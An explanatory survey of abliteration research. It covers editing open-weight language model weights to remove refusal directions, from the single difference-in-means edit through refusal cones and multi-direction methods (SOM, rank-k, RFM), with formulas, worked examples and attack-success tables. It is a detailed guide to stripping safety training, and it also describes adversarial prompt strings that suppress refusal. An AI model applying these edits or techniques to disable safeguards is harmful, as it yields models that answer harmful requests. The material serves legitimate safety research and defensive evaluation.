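# Refinements of abliteration beyond a single refusal direction

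## The basic edit and its shortcomings

Abliteration suppresses a language model's refusals by editing its weights. It applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and it doesn't require ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. In its simplest form, a person runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, compares the model's internal activity on the two sets, and alters some of its matrices so that they can no longer produce that difference. Researchers and hobbyists have used the technique since 2024. Later versions change nearly every part of this procedure, and most of them began as fixes to the simple edit.

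### Open weights and refusal training

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text will continue almost any text, and developers teach it to refuse afterwards. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, describes the usual sequence, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on written examples of good answers and suitable refusals. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people preferred in side-by-side comparisons, or direct preference optimisation, which learns from such comparisons without a separate reward model. All of these procedures adjust the model's parameters. Refusal is therefore stored in them with everything else the model has learnt, and is included when someone downloads the model.

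A company that serves a model over the internet can also place separate filter models around it, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and modify the model itself. Earlier attacks modified the model by fine-tuning it on harmful data. Abliteration takes less work, requiring a few hundred contrasting prompts and no end-to-end gradient training, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). Defenders have as much reason to study it as attackers do, because if a simple edit can undo an open model's safety training, testing only the original reveals little about how modified copies will behave.

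### A direction for refusal

Transformer language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After all the layers have done this, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Two matrices in each layer write the updates to the residual stream, one in the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and one in the MLP block, which processes each token separately.

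Under what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, high-level features of a text, such as its topic or its sentiment, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. If refusal is such a feature, there is an easy way to look for it. Record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Average the recordings over the harmful prompts (μ_harmful) and over the harmless ones (μ_harmless), subtract, and scale the result to length one:

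r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

This is the difference-in-means direction. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common on average and leaves whatever distinguishes them, even if it is unrelated to refusal.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported the finding that made the method practical. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, it identified a single direction that passed two tests. When the direction was ablated, or erased from the residual stream, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the direction was added while the model processed a harmless request, the model refused. The tests matter because a difference in means is only a correlation. A direction that tracked only the vocabulary of crime would also separate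 harmful from harmless prompts, but there would be no reason to expect the model to refuse a recipe request when that direction was added.

Directional ablation subtracts from a vector h its component along r:

h' = h − (h·r)r

In an example with two dimensions instead of thousands, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The dot product h·r is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the component to subtract is 2r = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h' has no component along r. The part of h at right angles to r is unchanged.

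In this form the ablation is something done to the model while it runs, at every layer and every token, and it leaves no trace in the file. Abliteration makes it permanent by building the subtraction into the weights. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit replaces it with

W' = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. For any input z, the new matrix writes W'z = Wz − (r·Wz)r, which is exactly the old output with its component along r taken out. In the example, the matrix I − rrᵀ has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6) as before. Applied to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix that supplies each token's starting vector, the edit leaves the model with no means of writing anything along r. Many versions add a strength λ, so that W' = W − λrrᵀW. At λ = 1 this is the full edit, and at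 λ = 0.5 half of the component survives.

Whether the two forms match depends on the architecture. Some model families, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, rescale each block's output before adding it to the stream, multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor. Young points out that this brings back part of the ablated direction. In the two-dimensional case, if the factors are 1 and 2, the cleaned output (0.8, −0.6) enters the stream as (0.8, −1.2), up to an overall scale, and its component along r is −0.48 instead of zero.

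The edit did little harm to the 13 models' performance on the tests that Arditi and colleagues ran. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics mostly stayed close to the originals'. The clear exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, on which the edited models did consistently worse. The result shows that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals. It leaves open whether removing other directions would do the same, and whether refusal has parts that this edit does not affect.

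### How researchers score an edit

An edit has to remove refusals and leave the rest of the model alone, and researchers measure the two separately.

Residual refusal is the share of harmful prompts that the edited model still refuses. Evaluators identify refusals with a list of telltale phrases ("I cannot", "sorry") or a classifier model. The attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate. When Young ran Heretic, a tool that searches for good settings automatically, on Zephyr-7B-beta, the edited model refused 2 of 100 harmful prompts, an attack success rate of 98%. The term is misleading because a rambling or useless answer counts as a success as long as it does not read as a refusal.

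Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measure it as the share of benign prompts that the model refuses. In their experiments, adding a refusal direction raised both over-refusal and the refusal of harmful prompts. Ablating the direction they derived from safety prompts sharply reduced both, bringing over-refusal close to zero.

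For damage to everything else, the usual quick measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With P for the original model's probabilities and Q for the edited model's, it is the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over all possible outcomes. Imagine a harmless prompt to which the original model can begin its answer in only two ways, "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1. If the edit shifts these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is

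0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

If the edit flattens them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence rises to about 0.37, and if nothing changes it is zero. Abliteration researchers generally compute it for the first token of the answer and average it over harmless prompts. Young used 100 prompts in both of his studies. In his 2025 comparison, he counts values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant shift.

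The refusal count and the divergence need to be read together. In that comparison, the edited Zephyr refused 2 prompts at a divergence of 0.076, so the edit had removed nearly all refusals and barely changed the first token of answers to harmless prompts. The edited Qwen2.5-7B still refused 42 prompts at a divergence of 1.646, which is poor on both measures. Because the divergence covers only one token, researchers also run the edited model on standard benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

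### Where the simple version falls short

The most basic worry is that a single direction may miss part of refusal. It is computed from averages, and an average over requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm may not describe any of them well. Joad and colleagues looked beyond safety and computed separate directions for 11 groups of prompts. In some groups, models decline because the request needs an ability the model lacks, leaves out necessary information, or assumes that the model has a body. Ablating the safety direction removed most of the safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in these other groups.

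This gap is smaller than it looks for abliteration, because the edit targets safety refusals. The same team also built one direction from a mixture of all 11 groups, and ablating it suppressed refusal broadly across categories and models. So at least some of the shortfall came from the choice of prompts to average, and could be fixed without adding a second direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view and describe a refusal cone, a set of directions that each control refusal.

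A second fault is that the direction carries content that has little to do with refusing. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject, in tone, and in whether the model registers the request as harmful, and a plain difference in means can pick up some of each. Registering harm is separable from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts that Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal a few tokens later. They found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its training) has suppressed the refusal.

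The refusal direction also overlaps with the model's ordinary activity. Suppose activations average (3.6, 1.8) on harmful prompts and (3, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), the same r as before, and the two means lie 1 unit apart along it. The harmful mean has a component of 3.6 along r, and the harmless mean has one of 2.6. Full ablation sets both to zero, so closing a gap of 1 unit removes 2.6 units from the typical harmless prompt, which the edit was not meant to change. Young (2026) says that refusal is better described as an affine function, measured from an offset that plain ablation ignores. The harm can be severe. On an RWKV model, which uses a recurrent design instead of a transformer, plain ablation produced nonsense, while an edit that accounted for the offset kept the text coherent.

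The edit also changes the lengths of W's rows by unequal amounts. Each row produces one coordinate of the matrix's output. If W is the two-by-two identity matrix, both rows start at length 1, and after the edit with r = (0.6, 0.8) their lengths are 0.8 and 0.6. Real matrices are far larger and the change to any one row is usually slight, but it occurs in every edited layer, and later layers were trained on activations at the original scale. Some of the damage after abliteration may therefore come from this rescaling rather than from the loss of the refusal direction, but the mathematics of the basic edit gives no way to separate the two effects.

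Finally, the edit requires choosing a layer and a strength. Every layer yields its own difference in means, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. Joad and colleagues chose by testing candidates on held-out prompts. They selected different layers and token positions for their three models, and in Llama-3-8B they used one layer for ablating and a later one for adding. Young notes that in practice people usually set these values by hand. The strength λ is also hard to choose, because refusal persists if it is too low and the edit overshoots if it is too high. At λ = 1.5, for example, the vector (2, 1) from the first example ends up with a component of −1 along r, a negative value that may have been rare in training.

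Young's 2025 comparison of four abliteration tools shows how much these choices can matter. Yi-1.5-9B solved 70.89% of the GSM8K problems before any edit and 72.40% after an edit by DECCP, which makes a single pass with no search. That rise is within the test's margin of error. After an edit by Heretic, which searches for its settings automatically, the model solved 52.08%. This loss of almost 19 percentage points was the largest in the study, so an automated search does not by itself protect the model. However, the study's main results count refusals only for Heretic, and DECCP may also have removed less of the refusal behavior.

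## Is refusal one direction, several, or a cone?

Arditi and colleagues concluded from their ablation and addition tests that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later researchers mostly accept the experiments but dispute what they imply about how a model represents refusal. The dispute can be hard to follow because it mixes four different claims.

The weakest claim is that one direction is enough to control refusal, whether or not others would also work. A stronger claim is that several directions each control it, and the difference-in-means direction is only one of them. The still stronger cone claim is that if b₁ and b₂ each control refusal, so does every mixture of them with non-negative weights, which makes the number of refusal directions infinite. Some researchers suspect that refusal is non-linear, meaning it corresponds to a curved or patchy region of activation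 space that no fixed set of directions describes exactly.

Removing one direction can be enough to suppress refusal even if removing any of many others would also work. Evidence for a cone is therefore consistent with the original experiments and counts only against reading "a single direction" as "the only direction".

The claim that refusal is non-linear has the least evidence. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), which introduced SOM ablation, suggests that refusal may lie on a localised manifold, a curved surface within activation space. It bases this on plots of activations and on the finding that removing several directions works better than removing one. But removing several would also work better if refusal occupied a flat subspace with several dimensions, and Young says that only visualisation has so far suggested a non-linear region.

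### Learning a direction by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make the main case for cones in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched directly for directions with two effects, instead of averaging activations and then testing the result. Adding more of such a direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless prompts.

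Their algorithm, refusal direction optimisation, expresses these requirements as a loss, a number that is smaller the better a candidate direction r performs:

L = λ_abl·L_ablation + λ_add·L_addition + λ_ret·L_retain

L_ablation measures how improbable a prepared compliant answer is when the model runs on a harmful prompt with r ablated. L_addition measures how improbable a prepared refusal is when r is added at one layer as the model processes a harmless prompt. L_retain is the KL divergence between the ablated and the original model on harmless prompts, averaged over about 30 tokens. In the total loss, these terms have weights 1, 0.2 and 1. The search starts with a random vector r, then repeatedly shifts it a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and rescales it to length one. The model's own weights stay frozen.

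Wollschläger and colleagues generated the prepared answers and refusals with the model under study. They got the answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction on harmful prompts and the refusals by adding it on harmless ones, although any effective attack could have supplied them. The search therefore starts from a random point, but its targets are behaviour that the old direction produced. The team acknowledges that these shared targets may limit how distinct the resulting directions are.

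Their tests of the loss also show that a direction can cause refusal without being needed for it. When they trained a direction for Llama-3-8B without the ablation term, ablating it succeeded only about 20% of the time, compared with over 80% when both terms were reasonably balanced.

The team tried the method on seven chat models: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion. They trained on 1,184 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and a judge model scored the answers to a separate set of harmful requests. Ablating the learned direction worked about as well as ablating the difference in means, with attack success rates of 80.3% and 79.7% on Llama 3 8B, and 76.8% and 79.1% on Gemma 2 9B. But it reduced TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average across the models. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 70.8 before any intervention, 63.3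 without its difference-in-means direction and 67.9 without the learned one.

### From a direction to a cone

The cone contains every combination, with non-negative weights, of N basis vectors that have length one and are at right angles to each other. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues exclude negative weights because each basis vector is supposed to strengthen refusal, and subtracting one would work against the others.

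The cone contains infinitely many directions, so the algorithm samples them. At every step it draws directions uniformly at random from the cone, computes the same three-part loss for each, and adds the loss of the basis vectors. The basis vectors get their own term because they are the edges of the cone, where performance tends to degrade first. The algorithm then adjusts the basis to reduce the total loss and makes the basis vectors orthogonal again.

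To evaluate a finished cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it, ablated each one separately and measured the attack success rate. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Their box plots, which don't give exact figures, show the spread widening as the dimension grows, with more of the sampled directions working poorly. In Gemma 2 2B the weakest samples get markedly worse at five dimensions, and in the Qwen2.5 family small models degrade faster than large ones. They suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more separate refusal directions. The stream has 1,536 coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5,120 in the 14B model.

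The search aims for a cone in which every direction controls refusal, but it only approximates this, and less closely in higher dimensions. The directions cause refusal more reliably than they remove it. In the Qwen2.5 models, most directions made the model refuse harmless requests when added, even in high-dimensional cones.

A further experiment tested whether different directions work on different prompts. The team ablated several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful one for each prompt. For comparison, they ablated a single learned direction and randomly sampled the same number of answers. Using several directions did better with few attempts, which suggests that some directions work on prompts where others fail. The advantage disappeared with many attempts, when random sampling with a single direction was enough.

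### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

The basis vectors of a cone are at right angles, and it is tempting to conclude that each one stands for a separate mechanism. At the point of ablation they don't interfere. If r·v = 0, then removing v from a vector x leaves its component along r as it was:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

The next layer, however, takes the altered vector as input, and it may use the component along one direction to compute the component along the other. Let v = (1, 0, 0), r = (0, 1, 0) and x = (2, 1, 10), where the last coordinate represents everything else in the activation. Suppose the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. Without ablation, x becomes (2, 2, 10). With v ablated, x is (0, 1, 10), and the layer adds 0 to the second coordinate. Ablating v has halved the component along r, from 2 to 1, even though v and r are orthogonal.

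In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues learned a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They ablated each direction in turn on 128 harmful prompts and tracked the other through the layers. Each ablation weakened the other direction in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer considered. Cosine similarity here is an activation's component along a direction divided by the activation's length. In the example, ablation lowers it from 0.19 to 0.10, so v and r are not representationally independent. To find directions that are, they added a penalty to the loss equal to the squared change in cosine similarity, averaged over the first 90% of layers. They then searched for directions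 one at a time, each independent of the difference in means and of all those already found.

Several such directions exist. Ablating any one of them worked better than ablating a random direction, but directions found later in the search worked less well, either because the constraints accumulated or because a model has only a limited number of these directions. In Gemma 2 2B, success rose with each independent direction added to the ablation, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no improvement. This is good evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of refusal. However, it took four of them to beat the single difference-in-means direction, which suggests that averaging already combines much of what the search separates.

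Prompts can also suppress the first independent direction. An automated search found strings of text that did this when appended to a harmful prompt. The strings got past the model's refusal 36% of the time, about the same rate as ablating that direction. The standard for independence only compares how strongly two directions appear in the activations, so two directions could meet it and still feed the same final decision.

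### Evidence for a single control

Joad and colleagues find similar geometry but reach a different conclusion, describing their 11 directions as a shared one-dimensional control knob. The directions, each computed for a different group of prompts, are distinct. Most pairs have a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean identical, and several pairs are close to orthogonal. But adding any of them has much the same effect. On a test set built so that the original model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, steering Gemma-2-9B along each direction raised refusal to 92–100% for harmful prompts and 93–100% for harmless ones.

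At settings where the model refuses nearly everything, any two effective directions will look alike. The team also tried weaker settings and found the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals, though refusal rose more gradually with some of the non-safety directions. In one clear exception, adding the direction for incomplete requests to Qwen-7B left its refusal of harmful prompts at the initial 50%.

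The directions differ mainly in the reason the model gives for refusing. Adding the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, and adding directions from safety prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) shows the same pattern with a matched pair of prompts. Adding the direction specific to knowledge gaps produced more explanations of what the model doesn't know, and adding the safety-specific direction produced more explanations about safety.

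Ablation gave Joad and colleagues a less uniform result. On a shared pool of harmful prompts that the original models refused, ablating their core safety direction turned 12.5% of the refusals into answers in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that the safety direction removes most safety refusals. Ablating a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 groups did remove most of the refusals, turning 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% into answers. Almost any refusal direction can therefore make a model refuse, but removing refusal broadly depends on choosing the direction well.

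Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, addressed the disagreement by measuring how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that controls it reliably. Each extra dimension up to that number should make both adding and ablating more effective, and any further dimensions should help little. They tested one, two, three and five dimensions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent.

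For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction achieved nearly all of the available control in both models. It did not have to be one particular direction, since all three extraction methods worked on Qwen and two of them worked on Llama. The result supports Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough, and Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that different directions can work.

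Refusal behaved differently when Wang and colleagues induced it by telling the models to decline every request, including harmless ones. Even with five dimensions ablated, Llama kept refusing and Qwen's text became incoherent. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because they took the directions for instructed refusal from the ends of finished responses and the safety directions from the ends of prompts. Still, it fits the idea that "refusal" covers more than one process, and that abliteration targets the kind that one direction controlled.

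*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how refusal could involve many dimensions and still have a single control. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a collection of jailbreaks, fitted a linear map from its old activations to its new ones, and split the change into orthogonal components, ordered by size. After supervised fine-tuning, one component accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers, but the number needed grew to a peak at around layer 20.

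The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals learned in fine-tuning. Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One at layer 14 was active on words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and opposed the dominant component, making refusal less likely. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and reinforced the dominant component. A third responded to prompts that set an imaginary scene and dictate a cheerful opening for the reply. Removing it eliminated the model's ability to refuse that type of jailbreak but did not affect its refusal of other types.

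On this account, many dimensions feed into one dominant direction. Editing that direction affects all prompts, while editing one of its inputs affects only certain prompts. But Pan and colleagues studied only what one round of extra training added to one model. Their method leaves out whatever the model had learned before that round, including any ability to recognise harmful content.

### Does removal need many directions?

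A common argument for multi-directional edits is that refusal is represented in many dimensions, so an edit must remove many directions. This argument relies on unstated steps, some of which have better evidence than others.

Some of the support for the claim that refusal occupies many dimensions rests on a mistake. *Refusal Steering* (2025) examined one steering vector for Qwen3-Next-80B and found that the sizes of its coordinates tail off gradually. It took this as a sign that refusal is spread over many dimensions rather than concentrated in a single direction. But a single direction can have any number of non-zero coordinates. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has two, and rotating the axes would turn them into (1, 0) without changing the model.

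Finding several directions that predict refusal is better evidence, but a direction can correlate with a decision without influencing it. Cones and independent directions are stronger evidence because the experimenters intervened on them and the model's behaviour changed. These results make it reasonable to think that refusal involves more than one direction in the models tested.

The argument also needs the usually unstated premise that the remaining dimensions can sustain refusal after one is removed. Suppose a model represents refusal in two dimensions, and harmful prompts produce the activation (3, 3). If the model refuses only when both coordinates exceed 1, ablating either coordinate stops the refusal. If it refuses when at least one coordinate exceeds 1, ablating the first leaves (0, 3) and the model still refuses. Ablating the diagonal direction (1, 1) would stop this second model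 from refusing, because it reduces (3, 3) to zero. But if some harmful prompts produced (3, 0) and others (0, 3), ablating the diagonal would fail, since it turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5), where the first coordinate is still above the threshold. The edit has to remove both directions only in this last case.

The cone experiments resemble the model in which refusal requires both coordinates. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated their 256 sampled directions one at a time, and most of these ablations were enough to suppress refusal, at least in low-dimensional cones. So the best-known evidence for a multi-dimensional representation is also evidence that removing one direction often suffices. Young notes that a multi-dimensional representation does not establish that removing multiple directions is necessary.

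A model on which every single direction fails and several together succeed would establish that refusal can involve more than one direction. Winninger (2026) reports something close to this in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. His method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. He compared it with the difference in means and his own replication of the cone search, editing the weights of four Qwen3 reasoning models and one Qwen2.5 model. He counted an attack as successful only if the model agreed to answer and gave harmful information.

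Attack success rate (%) after ablating one or more directions, from Winninger's experiments:

| Model | Difference in means, 1 direction | Cone search, 1 | Cone search, 5 | Winninger's method, 1 | Winninger's method, 3 | Winninger's method, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 | 67 | 72 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80 | 76 | 79 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51 | 52 | 56 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
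| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 23 | 34 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | not tested | not tested | 6 | 17 | 19 |

The most important result is for Qwen3 8B, where no single direction got above 23% attack success but five directions from Winninger's method reached 73%. Ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models unchanged, so the gain doesn't come from general disruption. In the 1.7B model, ablating random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%, so the gains there are less informative.

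The cone columns fit the earlier interpretation. Going from one cone direction to five adds only 3 to 5 points in the three models where one direction already works fairly well, but 11 points on Qwen3 8B. The smaller gains are what one would expect if the directions in a cone are largely substitutes for each other.

Refusal in Qwen3 8B may have fewer than five dimensions. When Winninger added his five directions to the model one at a time, the main one made it refuse harmless requests. The next did so for some sentences but soon produced garbage, and the other three had little or no effect. Most of the extra directions therefore help remove refusal but can't cause it, so they fail half of the test that Arditi and colleagues applied. They may be correcting an imprecise main direction. Winninger calls his choice of layers extremely basic, and he measured activations at fixed token positions,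 although these models can reason for thousands of tokens before they answer. A single direction measured at another layer or token position might do better.

On Qwen3 14B, even removing five directions failed. Either the model's refusal is spread across more directions, or the problem is something other than the number of directions. The edits also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Winninger could not explain why. The low attack success may therefore be partly due to poor answers rather than refusals.

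Other mechanisms can make a model resist the removal of one direction without increasing the dimension of its refusal representation. Young lists several, including partial compensation by later layers and a case in which adversarial safety training moved a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal representation to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. Developers can also train models to resist the edit. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, accept that one direction mediates refusal "to first order", and then fine-tune models so that refusal survives the removal of the direction an attacker would estimate. The number of directions an edit needs therefore depends on the model and the method used to estimate them. For Qwen3 8B, Winninger's five directions still need to be compared with the best single direction that a thorough search over layers and token positions can find.

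## Removing several directions at once

Winninger's most successful edit of Qwen3 8B removed five directions from the same weights. Refusal directions usually overlap, and an edit that treats them as separate can leave part of one in place or remove their shared part twice.

### Ablating a span

Rank-k ablation removes k directions from everything that a matrix writes to the residual stream. It extends the weight edit of Arditi and colleagues, which removes one. Adding up multiples of the directions r₁ to r_k produces their span, a flat subspace with up to k dimensions, and the edit should leave no part of the matrix's output inside it. This requires vectors v₁ to v_k that have the same span and are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the edit is

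W' = (I − VVᵀ)W = W − v₁v₁ᵀW − … − v_kv_kᵀW

The subtracted matrix VVᵀW has rank at most k, which gives the method its name. At k = 1 the formula reduces to the basic edit.

To see why the vectors must be orthonormal, let r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.5, 0.866, 0) and h = (1, 1, 1). The two directions have length one but are only 60 degrees apart. Removing r₁ from h leaves (0, 1, 1), which has a component of 0.866 along r₂. Removing that component gives

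(0, 1, 1) − 0.866 · (0.5, 0.866, 0) = (−0.433, 0.25, 1)

Nothing remains along r₂, but the second subtraction has reintroduced a component along r₁, with the opposite sign. Reversing the order gives (0, −0.183, 1), which has no component along r₁ but some along r₂. Subtracting both of h's original components at once gives (−0.683, −0.183, 1), which overshoots along both directions because the part they share is subtracted twice.

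Making r₂ orthogonal to r₁ before editing solves this problem. Subtracting r₂'s component along r₁ leaves (0, 0.866, 0), which scales to the unit vector (0, 1, 0). Removing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from h in either order then leaves (0, 0, 1), which has no component along r₁ or the original r₂.

This has a drawback when the directions are nearly parallel. If r₂ were (0.995, 0.1, 0), about 6 degrees from r₁, the orthonormal vectors would be the same as before. The edit would erase the second coordinate completely, even though r₂ has only a small component along it, and that component might be an estimation error. Removing r₁ and then r₂ would be a less complete but gentler edit, leaving 99% of the second coordinate.

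SOM ablation, the method in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, removes its directions one at a time at the output of every layer, without first making them orthogonal. Repeating the removal at each layer helps. If the layers added nothing new, each pass would reduce what remained in the 60-degree example to a quarter, but it would remove only about 1% of what remained in the 6-degree example. Many SOM directions are closely aligned, so removing seven of them can take out much less than their seven-dimensional span.

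### Where the extra directions come from

The difference in means reduces all the harmful prompts to one average, so methods that look for more directions return to the individual prompts.

Gabliteration, as Young describes it, removes the leading singular vectors of a matrix D whose rows are the per-prompt differences between activations. The first singular vector is the unit vector v that makes Dv longest, so it captures as much of the differences as any single direction can. Each later one does the same among unit vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so the singular vectors are already orthonormal. For the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), the first singular vector is (1, 0), which is also the difference-in-means direction. The second is (0, 1), which describes how the prompts differ from each other.

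Prompts can differ in ways unrelated to refusal, such as topic. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) argues that when the same decomposition combines directions from nine categories of harm, the refusal signal they share is concentrated in the first singular vector, v₁, and the other eight mostly contain noise. Petrov concludes that removing all nine with equal weight dilutes the edit. It is plausible that the shared signal is concentrated in v₁, but the formula doesn't imply dilution, because removing v₂ to v₉ doesn't change how much of v₁ the edit removes, although it may damage other behaviour. The experiment can't show whether dilution occurs either, because the directions had almost no effect even before the decomposition, and the model still refused at least 9 of 10 test prompts.

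SOM ablation looks for clusters of harmful prompts. A self-organising map is a grid of prototypes, each of them a point in activation space. Training repeatedly picks the activation x of a random harmful prompt, finds the prototype w closest to it, and moves that prototype a small step of size α towards it:

w ← w + α(x − w)

Its neighbours on the grid also move, but less, so prototypes that are close on the grid end up in similar regions. After training, the prototypes cover the areas where harmful activations are dense. Subtracting the harmless mean from each prototype gives the candidate directions, 16 in the main experiments.

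With only one prototype, the update is a running average. Suppose the activations are the single numbers 2, 4 and 9, w starts at 0, and the steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Then w moves to 2, then 3, then 5, which is the mean. With a small constant step, w settles near the mean, and the researchers prove a bound on the remaining error that shrinks with the step size. Subtracting the harmless mean from this prototype gives the difference in means, and in this sense the map generalises the older method. The proof does not show that 16 prototypes give better directions than one.

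The classifier in Winninger's method is a recursive feature machine. It classifies an activation by its distance from labelled harmful and harmless examples, and a matrix M sets how much each direction contributes to that distance. Each round fits the classifier and computes its gradient ∇f, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, at every example. The average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples then updates M, which gives directions that affect the prediction more weight in the next round. The final directions are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and they are orthonormal because M is symmetric.

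Suppose two examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). The average of their outer products has eigenvalue 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Winninger's edit removes each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue divided by the largest, so it removes all of the first coordinate and a quarter of the second. He intends this to limit damage by removing less than full rank-k ablation does.

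If M starts with only one direction, the classifier responds only to that direction, so all its gradients point along it and the method never finds a second. Winninger therefore starts with the direction from a simple linear classifier and adds the main directions in which the activations vary. He estimates that the procedure takes seconds on a laptop's graphics processor, compared with hours for the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues.

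Singular vectors, SOM prototypes and recursive feature machine directions are all derived from how activations vary or how activations on harmful prompts differ from those on harmless ones, whereas the cone search selects directions by their effect on the model's answers. SOM ablation tests this effect afterwards, using an automated search that tries different subsets of its candidate directions and keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers.

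### Gains in attack success

The SOM researchers tested subsets of two to seven directions on seven chat models and on a Mistral 7B model with an added defence. They compared SOM ablation with ablating only the difference-in-means direction and with ablating a single direction learned by the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues. A classifier judged the answers to 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set.

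Attack success rate (%) in the SOM experiments:

| Model | No edit | Difference in means | Learned direction | SOM, 2 directions | SOM, best result (directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 59.1 (7) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 32.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 (6 or 7) |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 88.1 (5) |
| Qwen-14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 91.8 (6 or 7) |
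| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 93.7 (5 to 7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 96.0 (7) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 (6) |
| Mistral-7B with defence | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 16.4 | 25.8 (5) |

SOM ablation had the highest success rate on every model, but its lead over the difference in means was not entirely due to removing more directions. On Gemma-2-9B, a better single direction closed most of the gap. The two Llama models give stronger evidence for removing several directions, since neither single direction came close to the SOM result. However, the Llama-2 baseline is disputed, because the SOM team could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for the difference in means on that model.

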